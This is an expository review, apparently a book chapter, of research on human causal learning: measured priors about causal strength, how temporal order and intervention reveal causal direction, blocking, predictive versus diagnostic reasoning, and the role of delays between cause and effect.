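The result changes if people always choose the most likely hypothesis. With a prior of 0.75 on "strong", they answer "strong" after hives and "weak" otherwise. Because the food causes hives 80 percent of the time under the strong hypothesis and 20 percent under the weak one, the group settles at 50 percent "strong". Any prior between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same result. With a prior of 0.9, people answer "strong" even after a case without hives, and the group settles at 100 percent. If they saw three cases per round instead of one, it would settle at 98 percent. Griffiths and Kalish show that for such learners the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data, so the final answers do not directly reveal the prior. People often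 match probabilities, which suggests that many do sample hypotheses, at least in some tasks.

The computer must also generate data by the rule that people have in mind. Suppose the computer took "strong" to mean that the food always causes hives and "weak" to mean that it never does, while people still took them to mean 80 and 20 percent of the time. The group of samplers would then settle at 85 percent "strong" instead of 75. With iterated learning, researchers don't have to assume the shape of the prior, but they still have to assume how people think causes work.

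### Yeung and Griffiths' three experiments

In their first experiment, Yeung and Griffiths tested 432 people in the United States, 72 of them students and the rest online workers. Half judged proteins that might turn a gene on, and the other half proteins that might turn it off. Everyone completed four chains of twelve rounds, each starting from a different combination of 0.3 and 0.7 for the two strengths. If the chains had reached the prior, the final answers should not depend on where the chains started.

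The protein chains came together by the third round. Those that started at 0.3 and 0.7 ended at average strengths of 0.81 and 0.79 when the protein turned genes on, and at about 0.80 in both cases when it turned them off. The background chains had not come together after twelve rounds, with averages of 0.40 and 0.59 when the protein turned genes on. Yeung and Griffiths simulated people with a flat prior and found that for the background chains to come together, they would need about 30 rounds, or 120 judgements per person, which they thought would be too boring and tiring.

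The final answers for the protein had a standard deviation of about 0.33. The maximum for an average of 0.8 is 0.4, which would require everyone to answer either 0 or 100, so most answers were probably near 100, with a minority near 0. People expected the protein to work almost every time, whether or not the background was also strong. The sparse-and-strong prior makes it very unlikely that both causes are strong, but people's answers gave this combination more weight than nearby combinations. There were local peaks at all four combinations in which each cause either always works or never does. Yeung and Griffiths interpret this as a preference for deterministic causes, which earlier research had also found.

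The peaks are better evidence of people's expectations about the protein than about the background. A person with no expectations might copy the proportions on the screen. If 0 of 16 unexposed strands had the gene on, this person would answer 0, the computer would show 0 of 16 again, and the chain would stay at zero. Random variation would carry many chains to one extreme or the other. For chains starting at 0.3, copying alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.34 by the twelfth round, close to the 0.37 that Yeung and Griffiths found for the background. But copying would leave the average answer roughly where it started, so it cannot explain why both sets of protein chains rose to 0.8 within three rounds.

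The second experiment tested whether this prior predicted the judgements of 432 other people. They judged the protein's strength from tables with 8, 16 or 32 strands in each group, covering the whole range of rates evenly. Yeung and Griffiths left out only the tables that went against the suggested direction, such as a protein meant to turn genes on that seemed to turn them off. They collected 24 judgements for each of 810 tables and compared the averages with the predictions of ideal learners who differed only in their priors. The errors below are typical differences between the two on a 100-point scale.

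| Prior | Correlation, causes that produce | Error, causes that produce | Correlation, causes that prevent | Error, causes that prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.88 | 15.8 | 0.87 | 17.6 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.67 | 24.9 | 0.87 | 18.3 |
| Measured by iterated learning | 0.90 | 13.5 | 0.91 | 13.5 |

The measured prior did best throughout, although its lead over equal weights was small for causes that produce an effect. The sparse-and-strong prior did much worse on these causes, for which its formula treats the background and the candidate as competing. Yeung and Griffiths then varied α, which sets how strongly the prior favours sparse and strong causes, rather than fixing it at 5. The best value was 0.5, which makes the prior nearly the same as equal weights, since its most probable combination of strengths is only about 13 percent more probable than its least probable one.

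The third experiment tested whether the expectation was specific to genes. Yeung and Griffiths gave 360 online workers the iterated learning task with one of four stories, 90 workers per story: machines that detect a special kind of pencil lead, allergy medicines that cause hormonal imbalances, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who make molecules emit light. To measure how deterministic the expectations were, they calculated how far each final pair of answers lay from the nearest of the four fully deterministic combinations. Random answers would lie about 38 points away on average.

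| Story | Average distance from determinism | Error in predicting the gene judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Lead detectors | 17.0 | 13.9 |
| Allergy medicines | 19.3 | 15.3 |
| Music and dogs | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| Psychics | 23.6 | 11.4 |

People expected machines to be the most reliable and psychics the least, as Yeung and Griffiths had predicted, though the differences between neighbouring rows were not significant. Expectations about the background cause were similar in all four stories. In each one, people favoured strong candidates and thought it quite possible that both causes were strong.

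The last column is harder to explain. A prior measured with the gene story should predict judgements about genes best, but the priors about dogs and psychics did better than its 13.5. Yeung and Griffiths conclude that what matters is the shape common to all the priors. The instructions may also have contributed, since the third experiment repeatedly reminded people that each round concerned a new cause and effect, which would have discouraged them from carrying over what they learned in earlier rounds. Either way, the general expectation that the candidate is strong is more reliable than the details of any one measured prior.

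That expectation may also depend on the laboratory setting. Someone who reads that a company is testing a protein may reasonably assume the company has a reason to test it. This assumption would become part of the prior measured by iterated learning, even if the same person expects little from an arbitrary protein.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran the gene task on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The answers settled within eight rounds, and the resulting prior looked much like the human one, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the two by eye because the human data were available only as published figures. This prior predicted GPT-4's judgements on new tables with a typical error of 19 points for causes that produce an effect, compared with 21 for equal weights and 25 for the sparse-and-strong prior. For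 causes that prevent an effect, equal weights had the smallest error. Here too the method depends on sampling, and Zhu and Griffiths used a setting that makes the model vary its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that sample their answers from models that choose deterministically, whose final answers need not match their priors.

### Asking people directly

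For familiar things, such as study time and grades, researchers can ask people what they expect. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, collected 56 pairs of variable names. Fifty came from public datasets, five were absurd correlations such as ice cream sales and shark attacks, and one was "variable A" and "variable B". Without showing any data, they asked 92 online workers how much an increase in the first variable would cause an increase in the second, on a scale from 1 to 5. For ice cream and shark attacks, 86 of the 92 answered 1. For alcohol consumption and severe liver disorder, 85 answered 4 or 5. People agreed less, and were less confident, about pairs with middling average ratings.

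The researchers then showed 229 other people the same pairs, each with a made-up chart, and asked the same question. The charts ranged from no association to a strong one. Both the chart and the pair's average rating without data affected the answers. Their regression gives the following ratings for line charts. The weak and strong priors are one standard deviation below and above the average pair.

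| | Flat line | Steepest line |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prior (2.0) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Strong prior (3.7) | 3.0 | 4.2 |

When a chart showed a flat line, ratings for pairs with a strong prior fell but stayed well above those for pairs with a weak prior. Charts also changed ratings slightly less when the prior was strong. An ideal learner would behave in roughly this way, but the study cannot show whether people gave the prior the right weight, because the charts had no numbers on their axes, the charts for categories showed only two bars, and the ratings of prior belief were averages rather than probabilities for each possible strength. Different people also rated the pairs with and without data, so the study did not record anyone's belief both before and after seeing a chart.

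The question also asked only about increases causing increases, so a rating of 1 could mean either that a person saw no link or that they expected an increase to cause a decrease. People with these two beliefs should react differently to a chart that shows a rising trend.

*Contextualization or Rationalization?*, the follow-up by Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), has the same problem because it used those ratings to choose its labels. The researchers selected nine scatterplots that could be read as either a trend or a set of clusters and that split ten pilot viewers evenly. They gave the same plots different labels and asked 60 online workers to describe what they saw. When at least one pair of labels had a strong prior, 34 percent of the answers (123 of 360) used openly causal words such as "leads to", and 89 percent gave the trend as the main observation. With only weak priors, the figures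 were 3 percent (5 of 180) and 31 percent.

In interviews, all ten participants explained away at least one trend that conflicted with their expectations, and three said they did not trust at least one chart. One participant saw credit risk rise with savings and suggested that people with more savings make riskier investments, or that the data came from people who like risk. This participant was probably surprised because they expected savings to lower credit risk, but the rating scale could not distinguish that expectation from expecting no link.

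Asking for more detail also causes problems. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang (2025), described by Ambuehl and colleagues, people spent 100 rounds with a system of three variables. They then listed the probabilities they expected under every intervention and drew a causal graph. The lists predicted their later choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the lists. However, a complete list gets very long as variables are added, and asking about a link may suggest it to someone who had never considered it.

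### Can a prior be made to fit anything?

Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that much Bayesian research neither measures the environment that priors are supposed to reflect nor explains how the mind does the calculations. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that researchers can choose the prior, the likelihood and the measure of success after seeing the results, so a Bayesian model could fit almost any behaviour. They added that researchers seldom compare these models with simpler non-Bayesian ones.

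The objection is correct for a single judgement. With the two hypotheses from Currie's example, a person who is 95 percent sure of the cold-water cure after seven recoveries must have started out 77 percent sure. Any other confidence short of complete certainty would have implied a different starting point, so the judgement could not have counted against the model.

The second judgement does test whether people follow Bayes' rule, however, because the rule mainly constrains how judgements change from one set of data to another. A learner who started at 77 percent must be about 99 percent sure after 14 recoveries in a row, and after a single death must abandon the idea that the cure always works. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues made the related point in their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis that experiments can refute specific models, but no single experiment can refute the general Bayesian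 framework.

This defence works only if the researcher fixes the prior before the test. Lu and colleagues chose β = 20 because it fitted the same judgements they were explaining, so their result is open to the objection. Yeung and Griffiths avoided this problem by measuring the prior with one group, then predicting about 19,400 judgements by another group without adjusting anything. Their measured prior could have taken almost any shape, but they did not use the second group's judgements to choose that shape.

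Part of the objection still stands. Both groups used similar sliders and read the same story, so a shared habit of answering near the ends of the scale could have improved the predictions. Yeung and Griffiths assumed the noisy-OR rule both when they generated the data and when they made the predictions. They also compared only Bayesian models, explaining that delta-P and causal power have no priors to compare, so it remains unknown whether a simple non-Bayesian rule would have done just as well.

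### Does a group's prior describe any one person?

Yeung and Griffiths pooled all the final answers in each condition, four per person. They call it "undoubtedly a false assumption" that everyone has the same prior, but the pooled answers can't show how much people's priors differ. If 80 percent of the answers are near 100 and 20 percent are near 0, each person may be 80 percent sure that the next protein works, or four people in five may always expect proteins to work and the rest never do.

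Uncertainty within each person and disagreement between people have different effects once people see data. Suppose a food gives someone hives either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. If everyone in a group considers the two rates equally likely, each person should be 90 percent sure of the higher rate after one meal followed by hives. If half the group is instead certain of the higher rate and the other half is certain of the lower one, nobody changes their mind after the same meal. Before the meal, the pooled answers would have been the same in both cases.

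There is some evidence of stable differences between people. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mayrhofer and Waldmann, in which the preference for deterministic causes varied from person to person but was consistent within each person. Ratings made without data also suggest that people differ. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, differences between the 56 pairs accounted for 36 percent of the variation in these ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. Most people's ratings for shark attacks and ice cream were close to the average, but ratings for "variable A" and "variable B" were spread fairly evenly across the scale, so the average near the middle described few people.

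The average of many people's judgements can therefore follow Bayes' rule with a given prior even if no individual has that prior. Measuring one person's prior would take many more rounds than the 48 in Yeung and Griffiths' experiments, which were already too few for the background. A shorter test would compare the final answers from each person's four chains. If people's priors differ, one person's answers should be more similar to each other than to another person's.

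## How people decide which variable is the cause

Yeung and Griffiths told their participants that a protein might affect a gene, so participants did not have to work out which was the cause. Outside the laboratory, people often do, and correlation alone does not show which variable is the cause. They rely on the order of events, their own actions, what they know about the things involved, and their expectations about how reliable causes are. These clues usually agree, but when experimenters make them conflict, people tend to trust the order of events most.

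### Learning that causes come first

A cause must come before its effect, a principle psychologists call *temporal priority*. If a dog yelps after someone steps on its tail, the yelp did not cause the step. *One- and two-year-olds grasp that causes must precede their effects* (Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum, 2021) describes how researchers have lowered their estimates of the age at which children understand this. In 1976 Kuhn and Phelps asked children whether the water spilled because the cup fell or the cup fell because the water spilled, and children did not answer reliably until about age six. But the question also tests whether a child understands "because". In 1978 Kun asked children to point to a picture instead, and three-year-olds succeeded.

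Other researchers showed children an event A, then an effect, then an event B, and asked which event had caused the effect. In the first such study, by Shultz and Mendelson in 1975, three-year-olds tended to pick B, perhaps because it was the last thing they had seen. Most later studies found that three-year-olds could pick A, though older children did better.

Tecwyn and colleagues tested toddlers aged 12 to 35 months without asking them a question. The toddlers watched an adult operate a box with two controls, such as a dial and a button, and saw a sticker come out. Then they had a turn. The table shows which control they tried first, before the box had given them any feedback.

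| What the adult did | Tried A first | Tried B first |
|---|---|---|
| A, sticker, B | 29 | 12 |
| A on a separate box, sticker, B | 28 | 14 |
| A, B, sticker | 19 | 31 |

In the first two experiments, most toddlers chose control A, which the adult had used before the sticker appeared, over control B, which the adult had used afterwards. Closeness in time cannot explain this, because the sticker appeared about 1.5 seconds after the adult used A but only about 0.9 seconds before the adult used B. In the second experiment, B was also on the box that released the sticker, while A was on a separate box about 20 centimetres away. The toddlers were not simply copying the adult's routine either, since 26 of the 29 who began with A in the first experiment used A again instead of going on to B.

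The third experiment tested whether toddlers just prefer whatever the adult did first. They did not. The 31 to 19 split in favour of B could be due to chance on its own, but the difference from the first experiment is too large for that.

Tecwyn and colleagues found no improvement with age, but they accept that the toddlers may not have understood the principle. The sticker may have distracted them so much that they never registered B. A toddler who followed the rule "do whatever came just before the sticker" would make the same choices in all three experiments without knowing that causes must come before their effects. To separate the two explanations, Rankin and McCormack suggested hiding the events from children and then telling them the order. That would work with four-year-olds, but most toddlers would probably not understand the description.

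### What adults get from the order of events

The order of events can also distinguish causal graphs that correlation cannot. Suppose a device has three lights, and a person switches on the first. The second light comes on, then the third. This fits both a chain, in which the second light triggers the third, and a fork, in which the first light triggers both of the others. Records of which lights came on could not distinguish the two, however many runs they covered. But if the third light comes on before the second on the next run, this rules out the chain.

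Adults reason this way. *Time in causal structure learning* reports four experiments in which a Bayesian model predicted people's judgements well. The model excludes any graph inconsistent with the observed order. *Intervening in Time*, by Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, describes one of these experiments, in which people watched four short clips of a device with four components and ruled out the graphs that could not have produced all four.

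The order of events rules out some causal links but does not prove any. If an unseen cause triggered one light quickly and another slowly, the first would always come on before the second without affecting it. Similarly, roosters crow before sunrise but do not cause it.

When events seem to happen at the same moment, people can't use their order to tell cause from effect, and they become reluctant to link the events at all, according to research cited in *The order of things* (2014). This reluctance may explain a common mistake in experiments where a person switches on one component and every affected component lights up at once. If the true graph is a chain from A to B to C, people often draw an extra arrow from A to C. Bramley and colleagues think that people find it unnatural for B to cause C when the two light up together.

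### When the order misleads

People sometimes learn of an effect before its cause, as when they see smoke before they see the fire. Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), in *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, argue that people still learn a link that runs from fire to smoke, because they know which produces the other. People without this knowledge can mistake the order in which they learn of events for the order in which the events happened.

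In 2006, Lagnado and Sloman gave people a story about a virus spreading through a computer network. Each infected computer passed the virus on with some probability, and the delays varied, so infections could appear in a different order from the one in which they happened. Over many trials, people saw which computers became infected and when, and tried to work out which were connected. Bramley and colleagues report that people preferred networks that matched the order in which infections appeared, even when the pattern of which computers were infected together pointed to another network.

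An invented example shows how much contrary evidence people can overlook. Suppose the virus always starts at computer A. A can infect B, and B can infect C and D, with each link working 80 percent of the time. Delays make the infections always show up in the order A, D, C, B. Someone who trusts this order might infer a chain from A to D to C to B. Under that chain, B could catch the virus only if C and D both had it, but in about 29 of every 100 trials B would be infected while C, D or both stayed clean. Someone who instead infers that A infects each of the others directly should expect B to stay clean while C or D is infected in about 17 of every 100 trials, but this would never happen.

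To fit the data and keep the apparent order, a graph needs an arrow from each computer to every computer that shows the infection later. That takes six arrows, whereas a graph that ignores the apparent order can explain the data with three. An ideal learner who was completely certain that the display was right would choose the six-arrow graph. One who had even a little doubt would soon switch to the simpler graph as they saw more trials.

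Lagnado and Sloman's participants had good reason to doubt the display. *Time and Causality across the Sciences*, edited by Samantha Kleinberg, notes in its introduction that such errors may persist even when people know that the order they observe may be wrong. Bramley and colleagues add that in other experiments people often still treated the timing of events as evidence after researchers had told them to ignore it. People's trust in order is therefore hard to explain as a reasonable prior that failed in an unusual case, because the instructions should have weakened it.

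One explanation, from *Beyond covariation* (Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues, 2007), is that people use clues such as the order of events, intervention and prior knowledge to settle on one graph, then use the data to confirm or reject it. They do not use the data to choose among all possible graphs. Because they can hold only a few graphs in mind, they may never test the right one if the order of events suggests a wrong one. This agrees with the earlier finding that people do much better when a researcher gives them two graphs to compare than when they have to come up with one themselves.

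The order of events may also be less independent as evidence than it seems, because people's beliefs about causes can change the order they report. In *Does the "Why" Tell Us the "When"?*, people played with a simulated physical world on a computer until they had firm beliefs about what caused what. They then reported events in the order that fitted those beliefs, even when the true order was the reverse. *Causality Influences Children's and Adults' Experience of Temporal Order* found that children do this as well. The effect applies to events very close together in time, so when X and Y are nearly simultaneous, a person who believes that X causes Y may see X happen first and take that as further evidence for the belief.

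### Do causes always work, or do effects always need them?

Sometimes people don't know which variable came first. Suppose a laboratory tests twelve blood samples for two substances, X and Y. Four samples contain both, four contain only X, four contain neither, and none contain only Y.

A learner who expects causes to guarantee their effects should conclude that Y causes X, because X is present whenever Y is, but Y is missing from half of the samples that contain X. A learner who expects effects to require their causes should conclude that X causes Y, because Y never appears without X, but X appears four times without Y. Philosophers call a cause *sufficient* if it guarantees its effect and *necessary* if the effect cannot occur without it.

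Bayes' rule shows how strongly each expectation favours a causal direction. Suppose the first learner expects an effect to occur 90 percent of the time when its cause is present and 50 percent of the time when the cause is absent. The second learner expects 50 percent and 10 percent, respectively. For each type of sample, the table gives the probability that the effect does or does not occur, given whether the cause did.

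| Sample | First learner, X causes Y | First learner, Y causes X | Second learner, X causes Y | Second learner, Y causes X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only X | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Samples with both substances or neither are equally probable in both directions, so all the evidence comes from the samples with only X. Each of these multiplies the first learner's odds that Y causes X by five, and the second learner's odds that X causes Y by five. After four of them, each learner favours their own answer by 625 to 1. (The probability of the cause itself makes no difference here, because eight samples contain X and eight lack Y.)

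Without either expectation, a learner who uses the noisy-OR rule and gives every strength equal weight favours "Y causes X" by only 1.8 to 1. That slight preference comes from the rule, which makes an effect more likely on average when its cause is present than the cause's strength alone would. The sparse-and-strong prior does little to distinguish the two directions, because it depends only on the difference between the strengths of the candidate and the background. This difference is 0.5 in both directions at the strengths that fit the samples best.

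Mayrhofer and Waldmann tested these expectations in three experiments. People saw data on two variables and chose which was the cause and which was the effect. In the first experiment, some people favoured sufficient causes and others favoured necessary ones, but each person was consistent, and their preference predicted which variable they chose as the cause. The second experiment showed that researchers can change this preference. In the third, the preference seemed to be the same across different topics, so it is probably not just knowledge about one kind of cause. Mayrhofer and Waldmann suggest that people may not calculate probabilities but follow simpler rules that give the same result, such as looking for the variable that never occurs alone.

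A group's average can hide such preferences, as well as differences between people's priors. If half the group expects sufficient causes and half expects necessary ones, the group will split evenly over the blood samples, even if each person is nearly certain.

Causes don't always guarantee their effects, nor do effects always require a particular cause. Paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain, occurs only in people who have had syphilis, but most people with syphilis never develop it. Someone who saw only counts of how often the two occur, together and apart, and expected causes to guarantee their effects would conclude that paresis causes syphilis. Similarly, decapitation never occurs without death, but death often occurs without decapitation. Someone who saw only these counts and expected effects to require their cause would conclude that death causes decapitation. People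 don't make these mistakes in practice because they know more about diseases and deaths than the counts.

### Acting, and knowing what cannot change

When people act, they know what started the sequence of events. If a colleague arrives at the office soaked, it is probably raining. But if you have just emptied a bucket over them, their wet clothes are no evidence of rain. The example comes from Bramley and colleagues, who cite studies suggesting that people understand the difference between observing and intervening.

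Acting on a system does not help people find the cause if other things are still happening in it. In a 2017 experiment, also described by Bramley and colleagues, people clicked on the parts of a device and watched which other parts activated. When two clicks came close together, it was unclear which click had activated what. The successful participants, who identified most of the connections, left long, regular gaps between clicks and waited for the device to settle before clicking again.

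This also makes people's habit of switching on the component that sets off the most activity look more sensible. In most experiments everything lights up at once, so starting there can yield less information. But in the 2017 experiment people could watch the activity spread, so starting at the first component also showed them how the later ones were connected. Bramley and colleagues suggest that people bring to the laboratory a strategy that works well in ordinary life, where effects take time.

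People sometimes know which variable must be the cause before they see any data. Illness cannot change a patient's sex, and a daughter's eye colour cannot change her mother's. But people do not always use this knowledge. The medical students in Hashem and Cooper's study surely knew that illness cannot change sex, but they did not see how this was relevant to deciding which of two diseases caused the other.

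Some variables cause each other. More grass feeds more locusts, which eat the grass and starve, and then the grass grows back. Bramley and colleagues note that people often report loops like this when a researcher lets them. Gong, Pacer and colleagues (2025) show in *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time* that the order of events is a poorer guide to causal direction in such systems. If A and B trigger each other and B also triggers C, the events may repeat as A, B, C or as A, C, B, depending on the delays. A learner who infers direction from order would then get conflicting evidence about B and C, although C never affects B. In the 2017 experiment, people were substantially worse at identifying devices with loops than those without.

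### Do people keep causes and effects apart while learning?

In principle, people could learn which things go together without noting which is the cause. Some psychologists have argued that human causal learning is an elaborate version of animal conditioning. Their best evidence was *blocking*, which Leon Kamin reported in 1969. Rats first learned that a tone predicted a shock. Then the tone and a light came on together before each shock. When the light later came on alone, the rats typically showed no fear, although a shock had followed it every earlier time.

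Rescorla and Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with a simple rule. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

learning rate × (outcome − total strength of all the cues present)

Suppose the shock counts as 1 and the tone has reached a strength of 1. When the light is added to the tone, the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains no strength. Chapman and Robbins found a similar effect in people in 1990. Participants learned that a fictitious stock market rose whenever stock P rose but not when stock N rose. Later the market also rose when P and B rose together and when N and C rose together. B and C were equally perfect predictors, but participants rated C much higher. They still gave B some credit, although the rule implies they should have given it none.

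Waldmann and Holyoak pointed out another reason to doubt B. To find out whether B has an effect of its own, a learner must compare days with and without B while P stays the same. The market always rose with P alone, so B could not raise it further. B never rose without P, so learners could not test its effect in P's absence either. Cheng's allergy test had the same problem, because every spot on her back came up in hives. Learners should therefore be uncertain about B, which would also explain why they rated it low but not at zero.

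The two explanations make different predictions when the cues are effects. Suppose patients with a certain disease always have a fever, and a doctor later notices that they also always have a rash. A disease can have many symptoms, so the fever gives no reason to doubt that the disease causes the rash. Rescorla and Wagner's rule, however, does not distinguish causes from effects. If the doctor sees the symptoms before learning the diagnosis, the rule treats the symptoms as cues and predicts that the fever will block learning about the rash.

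In three experiments, Waldmann and Holyoak had people learn from cues described either as possible causes of one effect or as possible effects of one cause. The possible causes competed, meaning that people gave one less weight when another already predicted the effect, but the possible effects did not necessarily compete. This suggests that people keep track of causal direction while they learn, even when they find out about the effect before the cause.

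Shanks and Lopez (1996), in *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning*, replied that the procedure had several flaws, and concluded from three new experiments that direction makes no difference. Waldmann (2000), in *Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning*, reported four more experiments that again showed competition among causes but not among effects. Waldmann and Walker (2005) found a result that may explain the disagreement. People were best at taking direction into account when the task made few demands on them and the causal story was convincing, so a demanding or vague task can hide this ability. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a critic who finds no difference may have used too demanding a task.

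### Predicting effects and diagnosing causes

The causal direction people have in mind affects how they judge probabilities. In 1980 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people thought a blue-eyed mother was more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter than a blue-eyed daughter was to have a blue-eyed mother. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities must be equal. For example, if 300 mothers and 300 daughters in 1,000 mother-daughter pairs have blue eyes, and both do in 180 pairs, each probability is 180/300, or 60 percent. They concluded that people think more naturally from cause to effect than from effect to cause.

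Waldmann and Holyoak cite a similar pattern that David Eddy described in 1982. Doctors tended to use the probability of a symptom given a disease when they needed the probability of the disease given the symptom. These two probabilities can be very different. If 1 percent of patients have a disease, and the symptom occurs in 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the other patients, only about 7 percent of patients with the symptom have the disease.

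The probability of an effect given its cause usually differs from the probability of the cause given the effect, so people who give a higher number for prediction are not always wrong. The first probability divided by the second equals the frequency of the effect divided by the frequency of the cause, so prediction should get the higher number whenever the effect is more common than the cause. To tell whether people have made an error, a researcher needs to know what else they believe about the case.

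Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, collected those beliefs. Under the noisy-OR rule, if w1 is the strength of the cause and w0 is the combined strength of everything else that could produce the effect, then

probability of the effect given the cause = w0 + w1 − w0w1

If the cause occurs with probability c, then

probability of the cause given the effect = 1 − (1 − c) × w0 / [w0 + c × w1 × (1 − w0)]

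The fraction is the probability that the effect occurred without the cause. For example, if a cause is present 20 percent of the time and works 70 percent of the time, other causes should change the two judgements like this:

| Strength of other causes | Effect, given the cause | Cause, given the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Stronger alternative causes make an effect more likely but make it harder to infer a given cause from the effect. Fernbach and Darlow varied the strength of the alternatives by changing which property the baby had. A newborn baby with a drug addiction almost certainly got it from the mother, but a baby with dark skin may have inherited it from the father. They wrote 20 such pairs of properties, and 180 people answered questions about them on a scale from 0 to 100. Some questions asked for the two probabilities, and others asked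 for the quantities in the formulas.

| | Weak alternatives | Strong alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, people's answers | 70 | 75 |
| Prediction, formula | 77 | 85 |
| Diagnosis, people's answers | 82 | 59 |
| Diagnosis, formula | 79 | 61 |

People's diagnoses were close to what their other beliefs implied, but their predictions were too low and were best explained by the strength of the named cause alone. It seems that when people predicted, they thought about whether the mother would pass on the property and forgot that the baby could get it some other way. Predictions were not higher than diagnoses overall, so Fernbach and Darlow found no general preference for reasoning from cause to effect.

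The evidence for neglect in this experiment is weaker than it looks. Stronger alternative causes raised people's predictions by 5.7 points, while the formula predicted a rise of about 8. The observed rise was not statistically significant, but it is too close to the predicted one to show that people ignored the alternatives. The remaining evidence is the overall gap of about 9 points between people's answers and the formula, which could come from the wording of a question. To measure the strength of the cause, the researchers asked how likely it was that the mother's addiction *causes* her baby to be addicted. People who thought this meant how likely the baby was to be addicted would already have included the alternatives in their answers. The formula would then count the alternatives twice and overstate what people should have predicted.

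Fernbach, Darlow and Steven Sloman found the same pattern with other people and topics in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (2010). They asked medical professionals about mental illness, and undergraduates about people's goals and actions and about properties that pass from one thing to another. In all three studies, people neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect but not when they reasoned from effect to cause, and the medical professionals' training did not prevent this.

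Fernbach told Brown University (2010) that people often fail to consider hypotheses beyond the one they have in mind. That would explain why they overlook alternative causes more when predicting an effect than when diagnosing its cause. People who are given a cause and asked to predict an effect can imagine that cause at work without thinking of any other. If they are instead given an effect and asked whether a suspected cause produced it, they are led to ask what else could have. Diagnosis is slower, and children master it later, but the extra effort seems to bring the alternatives to mind.

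Eddy's doctors are an exception to this pattern, since they made their mistakes in diagnosis. The difference may lie in the tasks. Fernbach and Darlow's participants drew on their own beliefs about familiar things such as mothers and babies. A doctor often has to combine a disease's frequency with figures from the medical literature, and can combine them wrongly even after thinking of all the right alternatives.

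The 2010 studies suggest turning a prediction into a diagnosis as a remedy. A doctor predicting whether a depressed patient will be tired could first ask how often tiredness has another cause. The answer matters most when the named cause is weak and the alternatives are strong. If a cause produces the effect 30 percent of the time and other causes produce it half of the time, the effect will occur in 65 percent of cases, but someone who thinks only of the named cause will expect it in only 30 percent. If the named cause works 90 percent of the time, the same alternatives raise the probability only to 95 percent.

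## Expectations about the delay between cause and effect

The order of two events can rule out one of them as the cause, and the time between them also gives people clues. Most causes take a typical time to work. A radiator warms up within minutes of the boiler coming on, and a pill takes effect after perhaps half an hour. People more readily infer a causal link when the effect follows soon, when the delay is similar each time, and when it fits what they know about the mechanism. An ideal learner would show much of this behaviour, even without a firm prior about how long causes take.

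### Why a stream of events has no single contingency table

A contingency table needs separate cases, such as 120 mice, but events in daily life follow one another without being divided into cases. Gong and colleagues give the example of someone trying to find the cause of a recurring stomach ache. To fill in a table, this person must divide time into intervals, and the counts in the table depend on where those intervals begin and end.

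Suppose the person takes a pill at 8:30, 12:30 and 16:30, and has a stomach ache at 10:45, 14:45 and 18:45. The table below counts slices of the day between 8:00 and 20:00.

| Length of slice | Pill and ache | Pill only | Ache only | Neither | Delta-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Each ache comes exactly two and a quarter hours after a pill, which is a reason to suspect that the pills cause the aches. But if we divide the time into two-hour slices and compare those with and without a pill, the pills seem to prevent aches. Three-hour slices give the same impression more weakly, and in one of the two slices that contain both events, the ache came before the pill. With four-hour slices, every slice contains a pill, so no comparison is possible.

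Counting forward from each pill would work better, but the person would have to decide how long to wait. A short wait would miss slow effects, and a long one would include aches from other causes. To choose well, they must already know roughly how long the pill takes to act.

Tables also discard evidence about timing. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, points out that a table covering three months of side effects treats light-headedness moments after the first dose the same as light-headedness weeks later. To see how much evidence this can lose, suppose a lamp flickers at random about once every 20 seconds, and someone presses a button and sees a flicker within a tenth of a second. Chance would produce that 0.5 percent of the time, so if a working button always produces an immediate flicker, this one press favours a link by 200 to 1.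 If the person recorded only whether the lamp flickered within a minute of the press, chance would produce a "yes" 95 percent of the time, and the same press would favour a link by only 1.05 to 1.

Timing is also evidence, so people who learn from two or three episodes may have far more evidence than a table of two or three cases contains. They therefore need a weaker prior to reach the same conclusion. Krynski applies this to the children who decided that a toy was a blicket after seeing it start a machine a few times. The machine started at the moment the toy touched it, and coincidence rarely produces such exact timing. He also cites a 2004 study by Schulz and Gopnik, in which children saw an experimenter start a machine by talking to it. The children had said beforehand that talking would not work, but after one demonstration most of them tried to stop the machine by talking instead of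 pressing a button.

### Short delays

*Contiguity* is closeness in time between a candidate cause and an effect. In 1989 David Shanks and colleagues had people press a space bar, which could make a figure appear on a computer screen. The longer the figure took to appear, the weaker people judged the link to be. When the delay was more than two seconds, people no longer detected even a strong contingency of 0.75.

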